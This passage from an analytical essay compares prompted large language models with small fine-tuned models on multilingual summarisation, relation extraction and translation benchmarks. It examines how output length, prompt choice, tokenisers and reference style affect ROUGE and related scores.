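| mBART-50 after English summarisation training | 2.39 / 24.15 | 2.40 / 24.21 | 2.44 / 24.28 | 12.79 / 55.72 |
| SumTra | 13.82 / 56.32 | 14.09 / 56.67 | 14.47 / 56.92 | 15.20 / 57.85 |
| ChatGPT | 9.89 / 53.19 | | | |
| davinci-003 | 8.09 / 49.45 | | | |

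The claim holds for SumTra at every setting, but for mBART-50 only at 1,000 examples. With 50 examples, mBART-50's mROUGE score is about a twentieth of ChatGPT's, and with 100 it is still far behind. Parnell and colleagues count 1,000 examples as "few-shot", so the claim is defensible by their definition. But they recommend SumTra particularly for languages with 100 annotated samples or fewer, and in that range ChatGPT easily beats plain mBART-50 on average.

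French is an exception. With 100 examples, mBART-50 scores 14.53 / 48.42, just above ChatGPT's 13.75 / 47.41. With 50 examples, it scored only 0.26 / 21.06. In Spanish, its mROUGE stays at 1.18 with 0, 50 and 100 examples. The training settings probably explain these plateaus. The weights change once every eight examples, for at most ten passes through the data, so 50 examples allow only about 60 small updates, and early stopping could reduce that number. In most languages, the 50-shot model is close to the model before fine-tuning.

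The results on WikiLingua are similar. ChatGPT averages 10.27 / 53.91 and davinci-003 averages 10.45 / 51.57. mBART-50 averages 0.91 / 30.63 with 50 examples, 2.69 / 38.41 with 100, and 14.43 / 58.63 with 1,000. SumTra scores 13.59 / 55.84 with no examples.

The two metrics can also rank the models differently. On Bengali, ChatGPT has a higher BERTScore than SumTra with 1,000 examples (60.69 to 58.58) but a lower mROUGE score (3.99 to 6.11). Davinci-003's Bengali BERTScore (61.66) is slightly above that of an mBART-50 fine-tuned on all the available pairs (61.41). The Bengali BERTScores alone would not support the conclusion that the OpenAI models lack task-specific capability.

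The second row of the table shows that low scores can reflect the wrong output language much more than poor summarising. This version of mBART-50 had the same English summarisation training as SumTra's first half, yet it scores about 2.4 on mROUGE until it is trained on far more than 100 cross-lingual examples. Parnell and colleagues attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on English summaries damages a multilingual model's ability to write in any language other than that of the input. With 1,000 cross-lingual examples, mBART-50 recovers and scores 12.79.

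### What "zero-shot" SumTra had already learned

SumTra's score with no cross-lingual examples seems the fairest comparison for a prompted ChatGPT, since neither was trained on the cross-lingual pairs, but SumTra had still been trained on both halves of the task. Its summariser was trained on English articles and their BBC summaries from the same dataset, and its translator was a version of mBART-50 already trained to translate out of English.

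Parnell and colleagues tested whether the summariser had to be trained on CrossSum. They trained it on CNN/DailyMail and then XSum instead, and the results in Spanish and Bengali were about the same. This suggests that SumTra doesn't depend on the CrossSum articles themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether SumTra depends on the BBC's house style, because XSum, the last dataset used in training, also has BBC reference summaries.

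Parnell and colleagues also ran a more revealing cross-domain test, in which they trained on CrossSum and tested on WikiLingua, or the reverse, in Spanish and Arabic. Scores fell well below those of models trained and tested on the same collection, although SumTra with 100 examples still beat mBART-50 with 100 by a wide margin. So part of a fine-tuned model's score comes from fitting the style or subject matter of the collection it was trained on. SumTra trained on the other collection would have been a closer match for ChatGPT, which the experimenters did not train on either one, but the cross-domain comparison includes only SumTra and mBART-50.

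### Unequal conditions

Training was not the only difference between the two sides.

| | OpenAI models | SumTra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One fixed prompt per model | None needed |
| Choice of words | Random sampling, temperature 0.7 | Likeliest token at each step |
| Output length | No length requested | At most 84 tokens on CrossSum, 64 on WikiLingua |
| Input length | Whole article | First 512 tokens |

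Both prompts came from *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Summarization via Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Parnell and colleagues gave ChatGPT the "direct" prompt, which only asks for a summary in the target language, and gave davinci-003 one that asks for a summary first and then a translation of it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CrossSum, the direct prompt gave ChatGPT its lowest ROUGE-1 score of six variants, while summarising first gave davinci-003 its highest of three. So Parnell and colleagues happened to test ChatGPT with the weakest of the known prompts.

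Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. The model computes a score z for every possible next token and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At 0.7, it regularly picks others, so a second run would produce different summaries and somewhat different scores. This probably has little effect on an average over many articles, but less likely wordings are less likely to match a reference summary.

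The 512-token limit works against SumTra, though probably not by much on news, where the main facts come early.

Parnell and colleagues computed BERTScore with the encoder of the same mBART-50 version that SumTra uses as its translator, because it covers all their languages. An encoder so closely related to the fine-tuned models could hide their confusions. The researchers checked Spanish and Bengali with MoverScore and an unrelated encoder, multilingual BERT. The Spanish trends were similar, but in Bengali SumTra and mBART-50 were roughly level on average, whereas BERTScore puts SumTra far ahead up to 100 training examples. They trusted BERTScore because MoverScore dropped sharply for mBART-50 at 100 examples, where training should have helped. The check did not include the OpenAI models, so the size and direction of any bias in their scores are unknown.

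mROUGE has a gap as well. Parnell and colleagues used its language-specific tools only where the package has them, and scored Ukrainian, Azerbaijani and Indonesian with ordinary ROUGE. If their program had the common English-only tokeniser, the Ukrainian scores count little besides numbers and names in Latin script.

### Why a long summary cannot score well

Output length is the one condition whose effect on the score is easy to calculate. If the reference has n words and the output has m, with m greater than n, at most n words can match, so the formula for F1 gives

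ROUGE-1 F1 ≤ 2n / (m + n)

An output of the same length as the reference can score as high as 1. An output three times as long can score at most 0.5, and one nine times as long at most 0.2, even if it contains every word of the reference.

The Yahoo article is an example. The Spanish reference has 26 words and reports only the threat of a daily fine. Davinci-003 wrote about 220 words, in effect translating nearly the whole article, including the fine. Its ROUGE-1 could not have exceeded 2 × 26 / (220 + 26), or 0.21. Parnell and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "has not worked very well in terms of length reduction" here, but say the output relays the article's details well.

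ChatGPT's output for the same article has a different problem. It follows the article from the top and stops mid-word after 50 words, before it reaches the fine. The settings that Parnell and colleagues list would have allowed a much longer output, so they don't explain the cutoff. Fifty Spanish words are very roughly 80 tokens, so a limit like the 84 tokens allowed to the fine-tuned models might be responsible, but that is a guess from one example. If many of ChatGPT's summaries were cut off this way, its scores partly reflect the cutoff.

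### Asking for a shorter summary

Wang and colleagues had run into the same length problem in early 2023. After ChatGPT or GPT-4 produced a summary, they typed a follow-up: "Please make the Chinese summary shorter." They worked by hand on the ChatGPT website, so they used only 50 test documents per dataset, which makes small differences unreliable. Their baseline was an mBART-50 fine-tuned on each dataset. For CrossSum, the training data was 3,981 English articles with Chinese summaries.

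These are some of their CrossSum results. The 50 references average 36.1 tokens.

| Model and request | Tokens | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50, fine-tuned | 32.7 | 26.1 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 65.4 |
| ChatGPT, direct | 183.7 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 60.3 |
| ChatGPT, direct, then "shorter" | 66.4 | 22.1 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4, direct | 227.1 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 59.7 |
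| GPT-4, summarise then translate, then "shorter" | 62.7 | 22.6 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 63.1 |
| davinci-003, direct | 83.3 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 60.2 |
| davinci-003, summarise then translate | 44.7 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 16.9 | 61.3 |

One short request raised ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 from 14.2 to 22.1 with no change to the model. Reference summaries across the dataset average 35.6 tokens, so the highest possible ROUGE-1 was about 2 × 35.6 / (183.7 + 35.6), or 32 on the 0–100 scale, before the request and about 70 after it. These limits are approximate because they use average lengths. A mixture of short and very long outputs has a higher average limit than outputs that are all the average length. If half the outputs had 80 tokens and half had 287, the average limit would be about 42, not 32.

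ChatGPT's 14.2 is well below 32, so the limit alone doesn't explain the score. Rearranging the F1 formula shows that, at that length, a score of 14.2 means the long summary contained roughly 16 of the reference's 36 tokens. After the request to shorten it, about 11 remained. The fine-tuned mBART-50 matched about 9. ChatGPT's score rose because its summaries lost far more non-matching tokens than matching ones. If all 16 matches had remained, ChatGPT would have scored about 30 and beaten mBART-50.

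This means that mBART-50's lead on ROUGE-1 came from leaving things out. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT found more of the important content, because a longer text also matches more words by chance. Whether leaving things out is a skill or a convention depends on what the user wants from a summary, and the user can ask for it in the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also credit the step-by-step prompts with better results, and compare them to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Shorter summaries may be a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. On CrossSum, ChatGPT's direct, translate-first and summarise-first prompts produced summaries of 184, 155 and 133 tokens, which scored 14.2, 15.8 and 16.5. After the request for a shorter version, all three scored between 21.6 and 22.6. Scores for GPT-4's six variants also rise as the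 summaries get shorter, from 13.7 at 227 tokens to 22.7 at 57, with only one neighbouring pair out of order. Davinci-003 is an exception, because its direct and translate-first summaries were almost equally long but had ROUGE-1 scores of 18.7 and 22.9.

### How much of the gap was length

On CrossSum, the follow-up request closed about two thirds of the ROUGE-1 gap between ChatGPT and mBART-50 (7.9 of 11.9 points). It closed 45% of the gap on ROUGE-L, 29% on BERTScore and 12% on ROUGE-2. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on WikiLingua and on XSAMSum, a set of English chat conversations with summaries in Chinese and German. The table shows results for the direct prompt before and after the request.

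| Test set | ChatGPT's tokens | Reference tokens | ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 | mBART-50's ROUGE-1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossSum, Chinese | 184 → 66 | 36 | 14.2 → 22.1 | 26.1 | 66% |
| WikiLingua, Chinese | 177 → 50 | 50 | 20.9 → 28.4 | 32.1 | 67% |
| WikiLingua, German | 274 → 81 | 67 | 16.9 → 22.4 | 26.8 | 56% |
| XSAMSum, Chinese | 69 → 29 | 24 | 21.3 → 27.2 | 40.6 | 31% |
| XSAMSum, German | 75 → 43 | 30 | 32.0 → 39.6 | 42.4 | 73% |

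The CrossSum summaries were still nearly twice as long as the references after shortening, so a stricter request might have closed more of that gap. But length can't fully explain ChatGPT's lower scores. On WikiLingua in Chinese, it still trailed by 3.7 points when its shortened summaries were on average exactly as long as the references. On the Chinese dialogues, it trailed by 13.4 points with summaries only five tokens longer than the references.

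Wang and colleagues suggest that the models did not know the style of the references. The small gain on ROUGE-2 fits this, since matching pairs of neighbouring words depends on phrasing as well as content. Clumsy Chinese or a poorer choice of facts would explain it equally well, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Davinci-003's standing against the fine-tuned model also depended on the metric. When told to summarise and then translate, it matched the fine-tuned model on ROUGE-1 (26.2 to 26.1) and beat it on ROUGE-2, but stayed well behind on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

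Other general-purpose models had deficits that summary length could not explain. On CrossSum, BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, never scored above 3.0 ROUGE-1, and ChatGLM-6B never scored above 9.6. Wang and colleagues concluded that the open models of the time struggled with instructions that combined two tasks. In early 2023, it may have been fair to say that these models lacked the capability, at least under the prompts tried.

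English-to-Chinese WikiLingua is the only pair in both studies, so it gives a rough idea of how the follow-up request would have changed Parnell and colleagues' comparison. Their mROUGE is the mean of three ROUGE scores. Calculated the same way, Wang and colleagues' results are 14.0 for ChatGPT with the direct prompt and 23.1 for the fully fine-tuned mBART-50. Parnell and colleagues had 15.3 and 24.0, which is close given that the test samples differ. With the summarise-first prompt and the request for a shorter version, ChatGPT scores 20.2. In Parnell and colleagues' table, with 1,000 examples each, mBART-50 scores 20.4 and SumTra 21.1. On this pair, a better prompt would probably have brought ChatGPT about level with an mBART-50 trained on 1,000 examples, but not with one trained on the full 13,000 or so.

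Given the same instruction and language pair, Davinci-003 has an average score of 16.2 in Wang and colleagues' study but 10.8 in Parnell and colleagues'. Its summaries averaged 49 tokens in the first study. If those in the second were often as long as the one about Yahoo, length could explain the difference.

### Correcting for length

Before chat models existed, researchers had already warned that a summary's length affects its ROUGE score. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, plotted the ROUGE F1 of four systems against output length on CNN/DailyMail. The scores rose steeply at first and then declined, and no system gained from going beyond 100 words. Even randomly chosen sentences scored 24.5 at 43 words and 29.6 at 85. Sun and colleagues propose dividing a system's score by that of random sentences of the same total length. An 85-word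 summary made of an article's first three sentences scored 40.1, and a 43-word summary from a system that compresses sentences scored 36.2. After the division, the shorter summary scores higher, at 1.47 against 1.35.

Longer summaries therefore sometimes score higher, which is compatible with the ChatGPT results. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, found that most of 14 metrics favoured longer summaries. When they paired each article with another article's summary, so that quality could play no part, ROUGE-1 still rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points for every ten-percentile step in length, while BERTScore fell by 0.4 to 1.1. But their summaries came from BART and similar fine-tuned models, whose output is rarely much longer or shorter than the references. ChatGPT's summaries, at 184 tokens against 36, are far past the length at which adding words raises the score.

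A general-purpose model can move along this curve without any change to its weights. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo with worked examples of different lengths in its prompt. Its ROUGE-1 was 70.1 with five-word examples, 75.5 with ten-word ones and 67.7 with twenty-word ones, so the length of the examples alone changed the score by almost eight points. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) describes ways to hit a target length without training, such as generating several summaries and keeping one that fits, or having the model revise its draft. These methods maintained or improved summary quality.

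However, no requested length is neutral. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) tested several output lengths and found that ROUGE-1 was highest at 100 tokens, BERTScore at 50 and an LLM judge's ratings at 150. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) recommends reporting every system's average length and comparing only systems in the same length bracket. By that rule, ChatGPT's direct summaries should not have been ranked against mBART-50's.

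Shortening a summary can also make it less consistent with the dialogue, which ROUGE does not measure. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the dialogue summaries from 0 to 100. When ChatGPT was asked for shorter Chinese summaries, its grade for their consistency fell from 70.0 to 58.0, while ROUGE-1 rose by almost six points. mBART-50's summaries got 36.6 for consistency. ChatGPT may be biased when grading its own work, but its grades give no sign that the summaries with the higher ROUGE score were better.

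### Later models

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o with an mBART-50 fine-tuned on 19,530 examples from five domains, in six languages. Like the first version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o wrote relatively long summaries, even though its prompt included worked examples as well as instructions. They attribute the length to preference training that rewards detailed answers. Overall ROUGE-1 scores were close, at 26.0 for GPT-4o and 27.4 for mBART-50. On news, mBART-50 led by 27.2 to 19.8. GPT-4o led by 34.2 to 23.2 on technical and scientific articles, perhaps because mBART-50's input is limited to about the first thousand tokens of a document.

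Splitting the task into steps seems to matter less than it did in 2023, at least for some models. Ryu and colleagues compared a single instruction with separate summarising and translating steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, the LLM judge's average grades for the two methods never differed by more than 0.13 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B generally did better with separate steps. All the models still summarised less well into other languages than into English, so some of the difficulty of cross-lingual summarisation doesn't come from BBC house style or the comparison with a fine-tuned model.

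## Score comparisons in other languages and tasks

Length and phrasing complicate every comparison of summaries, but neither matters in relation extraction, where a model is given a sentence with two marked names and outputs one label from a fixed list. For "Priya Shah chairs Eastmere council", with the council and Shah marked, the right label might be "org:top_members/employees". If small fine-tuned models scored higher on summarization only because their summaries had the right length and style, they should not score higher on relation extraction.

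### Choosing a label from a list

Small fine-tuned models keep their lead in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026), which fine-tuned five small open models on up to 200,000 examples and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every prompt listed the allowed labels, and an answer counted only if it matched the right label exactly. The table shows results on seven general benchmarks for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one of the tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion parameters). None of the three models had worked examples in the prompt. The scores are F1 over the labels, excluding "no relation".

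| Benchmark | Relation types | Training examples available | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 11,297 | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 1,283 | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 9 | 8,000 | 0.864 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 94,222 | 0.812 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| TACRED | 41 | 68,124 | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 80,450 | 0.727 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
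| REBEL | 268 | 150,000 | 0.906 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | | | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

The tuned model's lead over the better of the two large models grows from 0.02 with four relation types to 0.22 with 268. A longer list of relation types leaves more borderline cases, such as whether a former chair still counts as a top member, and only the training examples show how the annotators decided them. But the benchmarks with longer lists also have far more training examples, so the table can't separate the effect of list length from the effect of training data.

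Christou and Tsoumakas also tested two collections of biographical and literary text, where the best tuned models averaged 0.833 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.578. Most of that difference comes from PG-Fiction, a set of fiction passages with 137 relation types, where the averages imply that GPT-5.4 trails by roughly 0.40. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled those passages, so much of what the small models learned may be GPT-4o's labelling habits.

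Answer format caused some of the lowest scores, even among tuned models. One configuration of SmolLM3-3B scored zero because it began to write out its reasoning instead of a label, and one of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.277 because it answered with labels from the wrong benchmark. Christou and Tsoumakas left Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because fewer than 11% of its answers were valid labels. They had limited answers to 64 tokens, so a model that reasons first may have run out of tokens before giving a label. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without reasoning, so its score of 0.693 measures its performance as released, under one inexpensive setup. Christou and Tsoumakas caution that their results don't show that small models are intrinsically stronger.

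### Translation

In translation, general-purpose models have scored higher than specialised ones in some comparisons and lower in others. The specialised model usually comes from NLLB, a family of models that Meta built to translate between about 200 languages. NLLB models are specialised for translation even before any fine-tuning on a particular language.

*GLOSS-MT* (2026), a study of translation involving Twi, a language of Ghana, tested some of the newest models. Three fine-tuned NLLB models did better than every other open system, but Google Translate and Google's general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better still. Fine-tuning mattered more than size, as the smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, scored 2.38 points higher after fine-tuning than the 3.3-billion-parameter version without it.

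The same study has direct evidence that style affects the scores. On the validation texts, giving the fine-tuned models a dictionary lowered their scores on chrF, a character-based metric, by 1.7 to 5.6 points. *GLOSS-MT* attributes the drop to a weaker match with the style of the references, not to worse translation.

NLLB was by far the strongest system in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), even though it was several years old. *OpenWHO* (2025), however, tested translation of health documents and found a different result for less-resourced languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating whole documents into or out of these languages, beat the largest NLLB model by an average of 4.79 chrF points. Two open general-purpose models, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemma 3, scored lower than NLLB on the same languages. In French, Russian and Spanish, all four models had very similar scores.

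Which of the same models performs better can also depend on the language. *TopXGen* (2025) found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 outperformed NLLB on Basque, Nepali and Urdu, performed about as well on Sundanese and Swahili, and did worse on some other languages.

Prompted models still have difficulty with languages that have very little data. *Ibom NLP* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on four minority languages of Nigeria. Translating from English without examples, the model averaged 21.5 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Five examples raised the average to 26.1, but most of the gain came from Anaang, which rose from 25.9 to 37.6. Five sentence pairs can hardly teach a language, so in Anaang they probably showed the model which spelling or phrasing to use. Translation into English scored higher, at 29.8 without examples. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus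 for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Bhili, a language of India. Prompting with examples worked best when translating from Bhili, while NLLB scored highest among the fine-tuned models.

### Summaries in less-resourced languages

Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) give the most detailed comparison for same-language summarisation, where the article and summary are in the same language, in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a small model with about 0.6 billion parameters, both on one language at a time and on many languages together, using XL-Sum and LR-Sum, a similar collection of news summaries in 40 languages. They compared these versions with three larger models prompted without examples: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Aya-Expanse (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Gemma 3, the newest of the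 three, dates from 2025.

The table shows ROUGE-L on LR-Sum for the seven languages in which they trained both versions of mT5.

| Language | Training pairs in that language | mT5, one language | mT5, many languages | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 452 | 18.7 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Georgian | 511 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 20.1 |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | 791 | 20.2 | 27.5 | 19.7 |
| Armenian | 920 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 20.5 |
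| Macedonian | 1,223 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 1,230 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 21.9 |
| Khmer | 3,888 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 15.0 |

The many-language mT5 beat all three larger models in these languages and in the six others tested. Its lead was largest in Khmer, where even an earlier many-language mT5, which Palen-Michel and Lignos had trained for the original LR-Sum paper, scored 31.3, more than twice Llama 3.3's 15.0. The BERTScore differences were smaller, at 89.9 to 85.9 in Khmer and 84.6 to 84.3 in Haitian Creole. However, an LLM judge tended to favour Aya-Expanse.

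The prompt asked the larger models for exactly two sentences, about the length of most references, so a missing length instruction can't explain the lead. Two sentences can still be longer than the reference, but hardly five times as long, as ChatGPT's summaries were in Wang and colleagues' test. The prompt did not specify the language to write in. Palen-Michel and Lignos removed English commentary from the answers before scoring them.

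The one-language mT5 is behind the best larger model or about level with it in languages with fewer than 1,000 training pairs, and ahead in languages with more than 1,200. Fine-tuning may need about that much data, but the training schedule could also explain the difference. Each update used 32 examples, training made three passes through the data, and the size of the updates rose gradually over the first 100. For a language with fewer than about 1,070 pairs, training ended before the updates reached full size. Haitian Creole had only about 42 updates.

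More training helped even when the extra examples contained no new human-written summaries. Palen-Michel and Lignos added as many as 6,000 machine-made pairs per language, built from Wikipedia articles in three ways. With the best method, mT5 scored higher than the best larger model in all seven languages, though by only 0.3 points in Haitian Creole.

A lead that small means little. Palen-Michel and Lignos report standard errors of at most 0.06 points, which are far too small to reflect the uncertainty from a limited test set. Even if the scores of individual summaries had a standard deviation of only 5 points, a standard error of 0.05 would require 10,000 test summaries per language. The reported errors probably measure only how precisely the average of 500 random resamples was estimated.

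### What the fine-tuned summariser learned

The crudest training method worked best in Sorani Kurdish. A program picked two central sentences from each Wikipedia article, and mT5 trained on them as if they were the summary. ROUGE-L rose from 29.7 to 43.5, higher than the many-language model's score. Copying seems to raise scores on this test set, perhaps because many references repeat whole sentences from the article. Llama 3, an older model with 8 billion parameters, scored 29.8, well above its 70-billion-parameter successor. Its ROUGE-2 was also high, at 24.9, as we would expect if it had copied long passages.

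The one-language mT5 models also copied heavily. In Sorani, 39% of the words in the reference summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 3% in mT5's summaries. So mT5 did not learn to reword articles as the editors had. It may have learned which sentences to copy and when to stop, which is partly skill and partly convention.

Burmese is in both collections, and there the choice of references changed the gap far more than it changed mT5's score.

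| Burmese, ROUGE-L | LR-Sum | XL-Sum |
|---|---|---|
| mT5, many languages | 37.9 | 35.4 |
| Aya-101, prompted | 13.8 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), prompted | 8.9 | 14.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 4.1 | 8.9 |

The lead over Aya-101, an open multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, is 24.1 points on one collection and 8.3 on the other. Both comparisons use the same models and language, so knowledge of Burmese can't explain the difference between the two leads. Aya-101 may have been trained on data like XL-Sum, but the other two prompted models also scored much higher on XL-Sum.

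### Replies in English

The smaller prompted models often failed by replying in English, although the prompt told them to write in the language of the article. Mixtral's output was in English 75% of the time for Georgian and 76% for Khmer. For Llama 3, the figures were 45% and 38%. Some of these replies were reasonable summaries, while others were apologies or requests for an article that was already in the prompt. Aya-101 almost never replied in English, and it had the best scores of the three in most languages.

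A rough calculation suggests that Llama 3's replies in English explain most of the difference between its scores and Aya-101's in some languages. In Georgian, Llama 3 scored 10.7 and Aya-101 scored 19.9. If Llama 3's English replies scored zero, the other 55% of its replies must have averaged 10.7 / 0.55, or 19.4. The same calculation gives Llama 3 14.1 in Khmer, where Aya-101 scored 13.8, and 19.8 in Lao, where Aya-101 scored 20.9. These estimates are slightly too high, because English replies can score a little above zero by matching names and numbers. Still, a user who gets an apology in English has no summary, so a measure of as-released performance should count that reply as a failure.

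Palen-Michel and Lignos also had Gemma 3 and Aya-Expanse translate each article into English, summarise it there and translate the summary back. Aya-Expanse scored between 4 and 16 ROUGE-L points lower than with its direct summaries. Gemma 3 scored up to 5 points lower in twelve languages and slightly higher in Lao. SumTra had done well with a similar chain, but it translated only once, and only a short summary, using a model built for translation. ROUGE may also underrate summaries from the longer chain. In Khmer, 92% of the words in the references occur in the article, so a direct summary can match them by copying, while a summary translated back from English may use different words.

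A scoring fault now looks like the more probable explanation for the exact zeros that Park and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in Pashto. Palen-Michel and Lignos warn of the tokeniser fault in Hugging Face's ROUGE and used mT5's own tokeniser, which cuts words into pieces. With it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 22.6 in Pashto, although its task was easier because the articles were already in Pashto.

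### Maltese

In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 open models of up to 15 billion parameters on eleven tasks in Maltese. They also fine-tuned mT5-Small, which has 300 million parameters, separately on each task that had training data. In a smaller test, they ran GPT-4o on 100 items from each of several tasks. The table shows the generation tasks for which they trained mT5-Small, scored by chrF for translation and ROUGE-L for the others.

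| Task | Training pairs | mT5-Small, fine-tuned | Best open model, no example | Best open model, one example | GPT-4o, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (OPUS-100) | 1,000,000 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Describing facts in sentences (WebNLG) | 13,211 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 58.1 |
| News headlines | 17,782 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| Summaries of EU law | 940 | 42.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 | Not tested |

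On WebNLG, the prompted Aya-101 scored higher than the fine-tuned mT5-Small, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high as mT5-Small. These results contradict Micallef and Borg's statement that the prompted models all did worse than the fine-tuned ones except on one classification task. The WebNLG training pairs were noisy machine translations, so mT5-Small had poor examples to learn from. On headlines, the best open models scored almost the same as mT5-Small.

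Many open models scored zero or close to it on generation tasks without an example in the prompt, but often not because their Maltese was poor. EuroLLM Instruct, with 9 billion parameters, had a chrF of 0.0 on a second translation test without an example and 68.7 with one. On headlines, its score rose from 0.0 to 28.0. Any two passages in the Latin alphabet share some sequences of letters, so a chrF of exactly zero almost certainly means that the output was empty. Averaging the 55 models' scores without examples therefore combines low scores caused by poor Maltese with zeros caused by empty output.

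The gap on EU law is by far the largest and the hardest to interpret. The documents are long, and the testing software shortened them to fit each model's input limit. Most models got identical scores with and without an example, which suggests that the software had cut out the example too. The experiment hardly tested better prompts, though they might not have closed a gap this wide.

The six classification tasks avoid empty outputs, because the software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels. One of them had no training data. On three of the others, the best fine-tuned model was a long way ahead of the best prompted one without examples:

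| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of Bible verses | 77.5 | 34.2 |
| Topics of news articles | 58.3 | 36.1 |
| Topics of EU laws | 67.1 | 18.5 |

BERTu, a 126-million-parameter model pretrained on Maltese, is the winner in all three cases. On the Bible verses, it scored 77.5 and a multilingual BERT scored 47.7, both fine-tuned on the same 860 examples. The two models differ mainly in how much Maltese was in their pretraining data, so the 30-point difference is good evidence that learning the language matters separately from learning the labels.

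On general topic labels, adding one example to the prompt raised the best prompted score from 60.9 to 74.3, compared with 84.9 for BERTu. On sentiment, Aya-101 with one example scored higher than BERTu (86.5 vs. 83.0). mT5-Small scored 100 on sentiment, which Micallef and Borg suggest may be because the task is simple. But the next-best score was 86.5, so a leak or an error in the data seems at least as likely.

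Among the prompted models, earlier training on Maltese mattered more than any other factor Micallef and Borg examined. Larger models seemed to do better, but excluding the models known to have trained on Maltese eliminated or even reversed that relationship.

### When the gap is large and when it reverses

Maynez and colleagues had already benchmarked large models on conditional generation (producing text from a given input) in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023). The later studies cover enough languages and tasks to suggest when a small fine-tuned model is likely to lead by a wide margin.

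The gap tends to be larger when there are many training pairs from the same source as the test. On LR-Sum, the multilingual mT5 led the best larger model by less than 8 points in every language with fewer than 1,000 pairs. It led by 10 to 14 points in Pashto, Lao and Burmese, which each have between 7,900 and 14,400 pairs in LR-Sum. Gaps also tend to be larger when a task has fixed conventions that the prompt doesn't explain, such as the long lists of relation types and the EU law topics.

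A prompted model is weaker in a language when it has trained on little text in it, but such languages usually have few examples for fine-tuning too. In Haitian Creole, with 452 pairs, mT5 led by less than 3 points. The largest gaps occur where general text is scarce but people have collected thousands of examples of the task.

Gaps shrink or reverse when the training pairs are poor, as with WebNLG in Maltese, or when the prompted model is a strong commercial one, as in *OpenWHO* and *GLOSS-MT*. Palen-Michel and Lignos tested only open models, as did Micallef and Borg in their main experiment, so the largest gaps they found may be weak evidence about the best models available. A fine-tuned model can also lose despite having plenty of training pairs. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 93,000 of GPT-5-Chat's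 rewrites, but it lost 64% of comparisons with GPT-5-Chat, which was also the judge.

None of these comparisons can separate skill at the task from knowledge of a dataset's conventions, because the fine-tuned models' training data generally came from the same datasets as the test references.

The Amharic and Somali results come closest to separating the two. LR-Sum has test articles in these languages but no training pairs, so mT5 was trained on nearly 6,000 BBC pairs in each. Its lead on LR-Sum was only 2.6 points in Amharic and 4.8 in Somali, compared with 20.1 in Khmer, where it was trained on 3,888 LR-Sum pairs. We would expect this if much of the lead came from matching the source. But mT5 was also trained on LR-Sum summaries in other languages, and Khmer differs from Amharic and Somali in more than its training data. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which have three of the four largest leads,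 are also written without spaces between words, so their ROUGE scores depend heavily on the tokeniser.

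## What human readers prefer

People can judge a summary against the article itself, without a reference summary that might favour one kind of model. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked readers to do this for English news. The readers clearly preferred the system with the lowest ROUGE scores.

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned news summarisers

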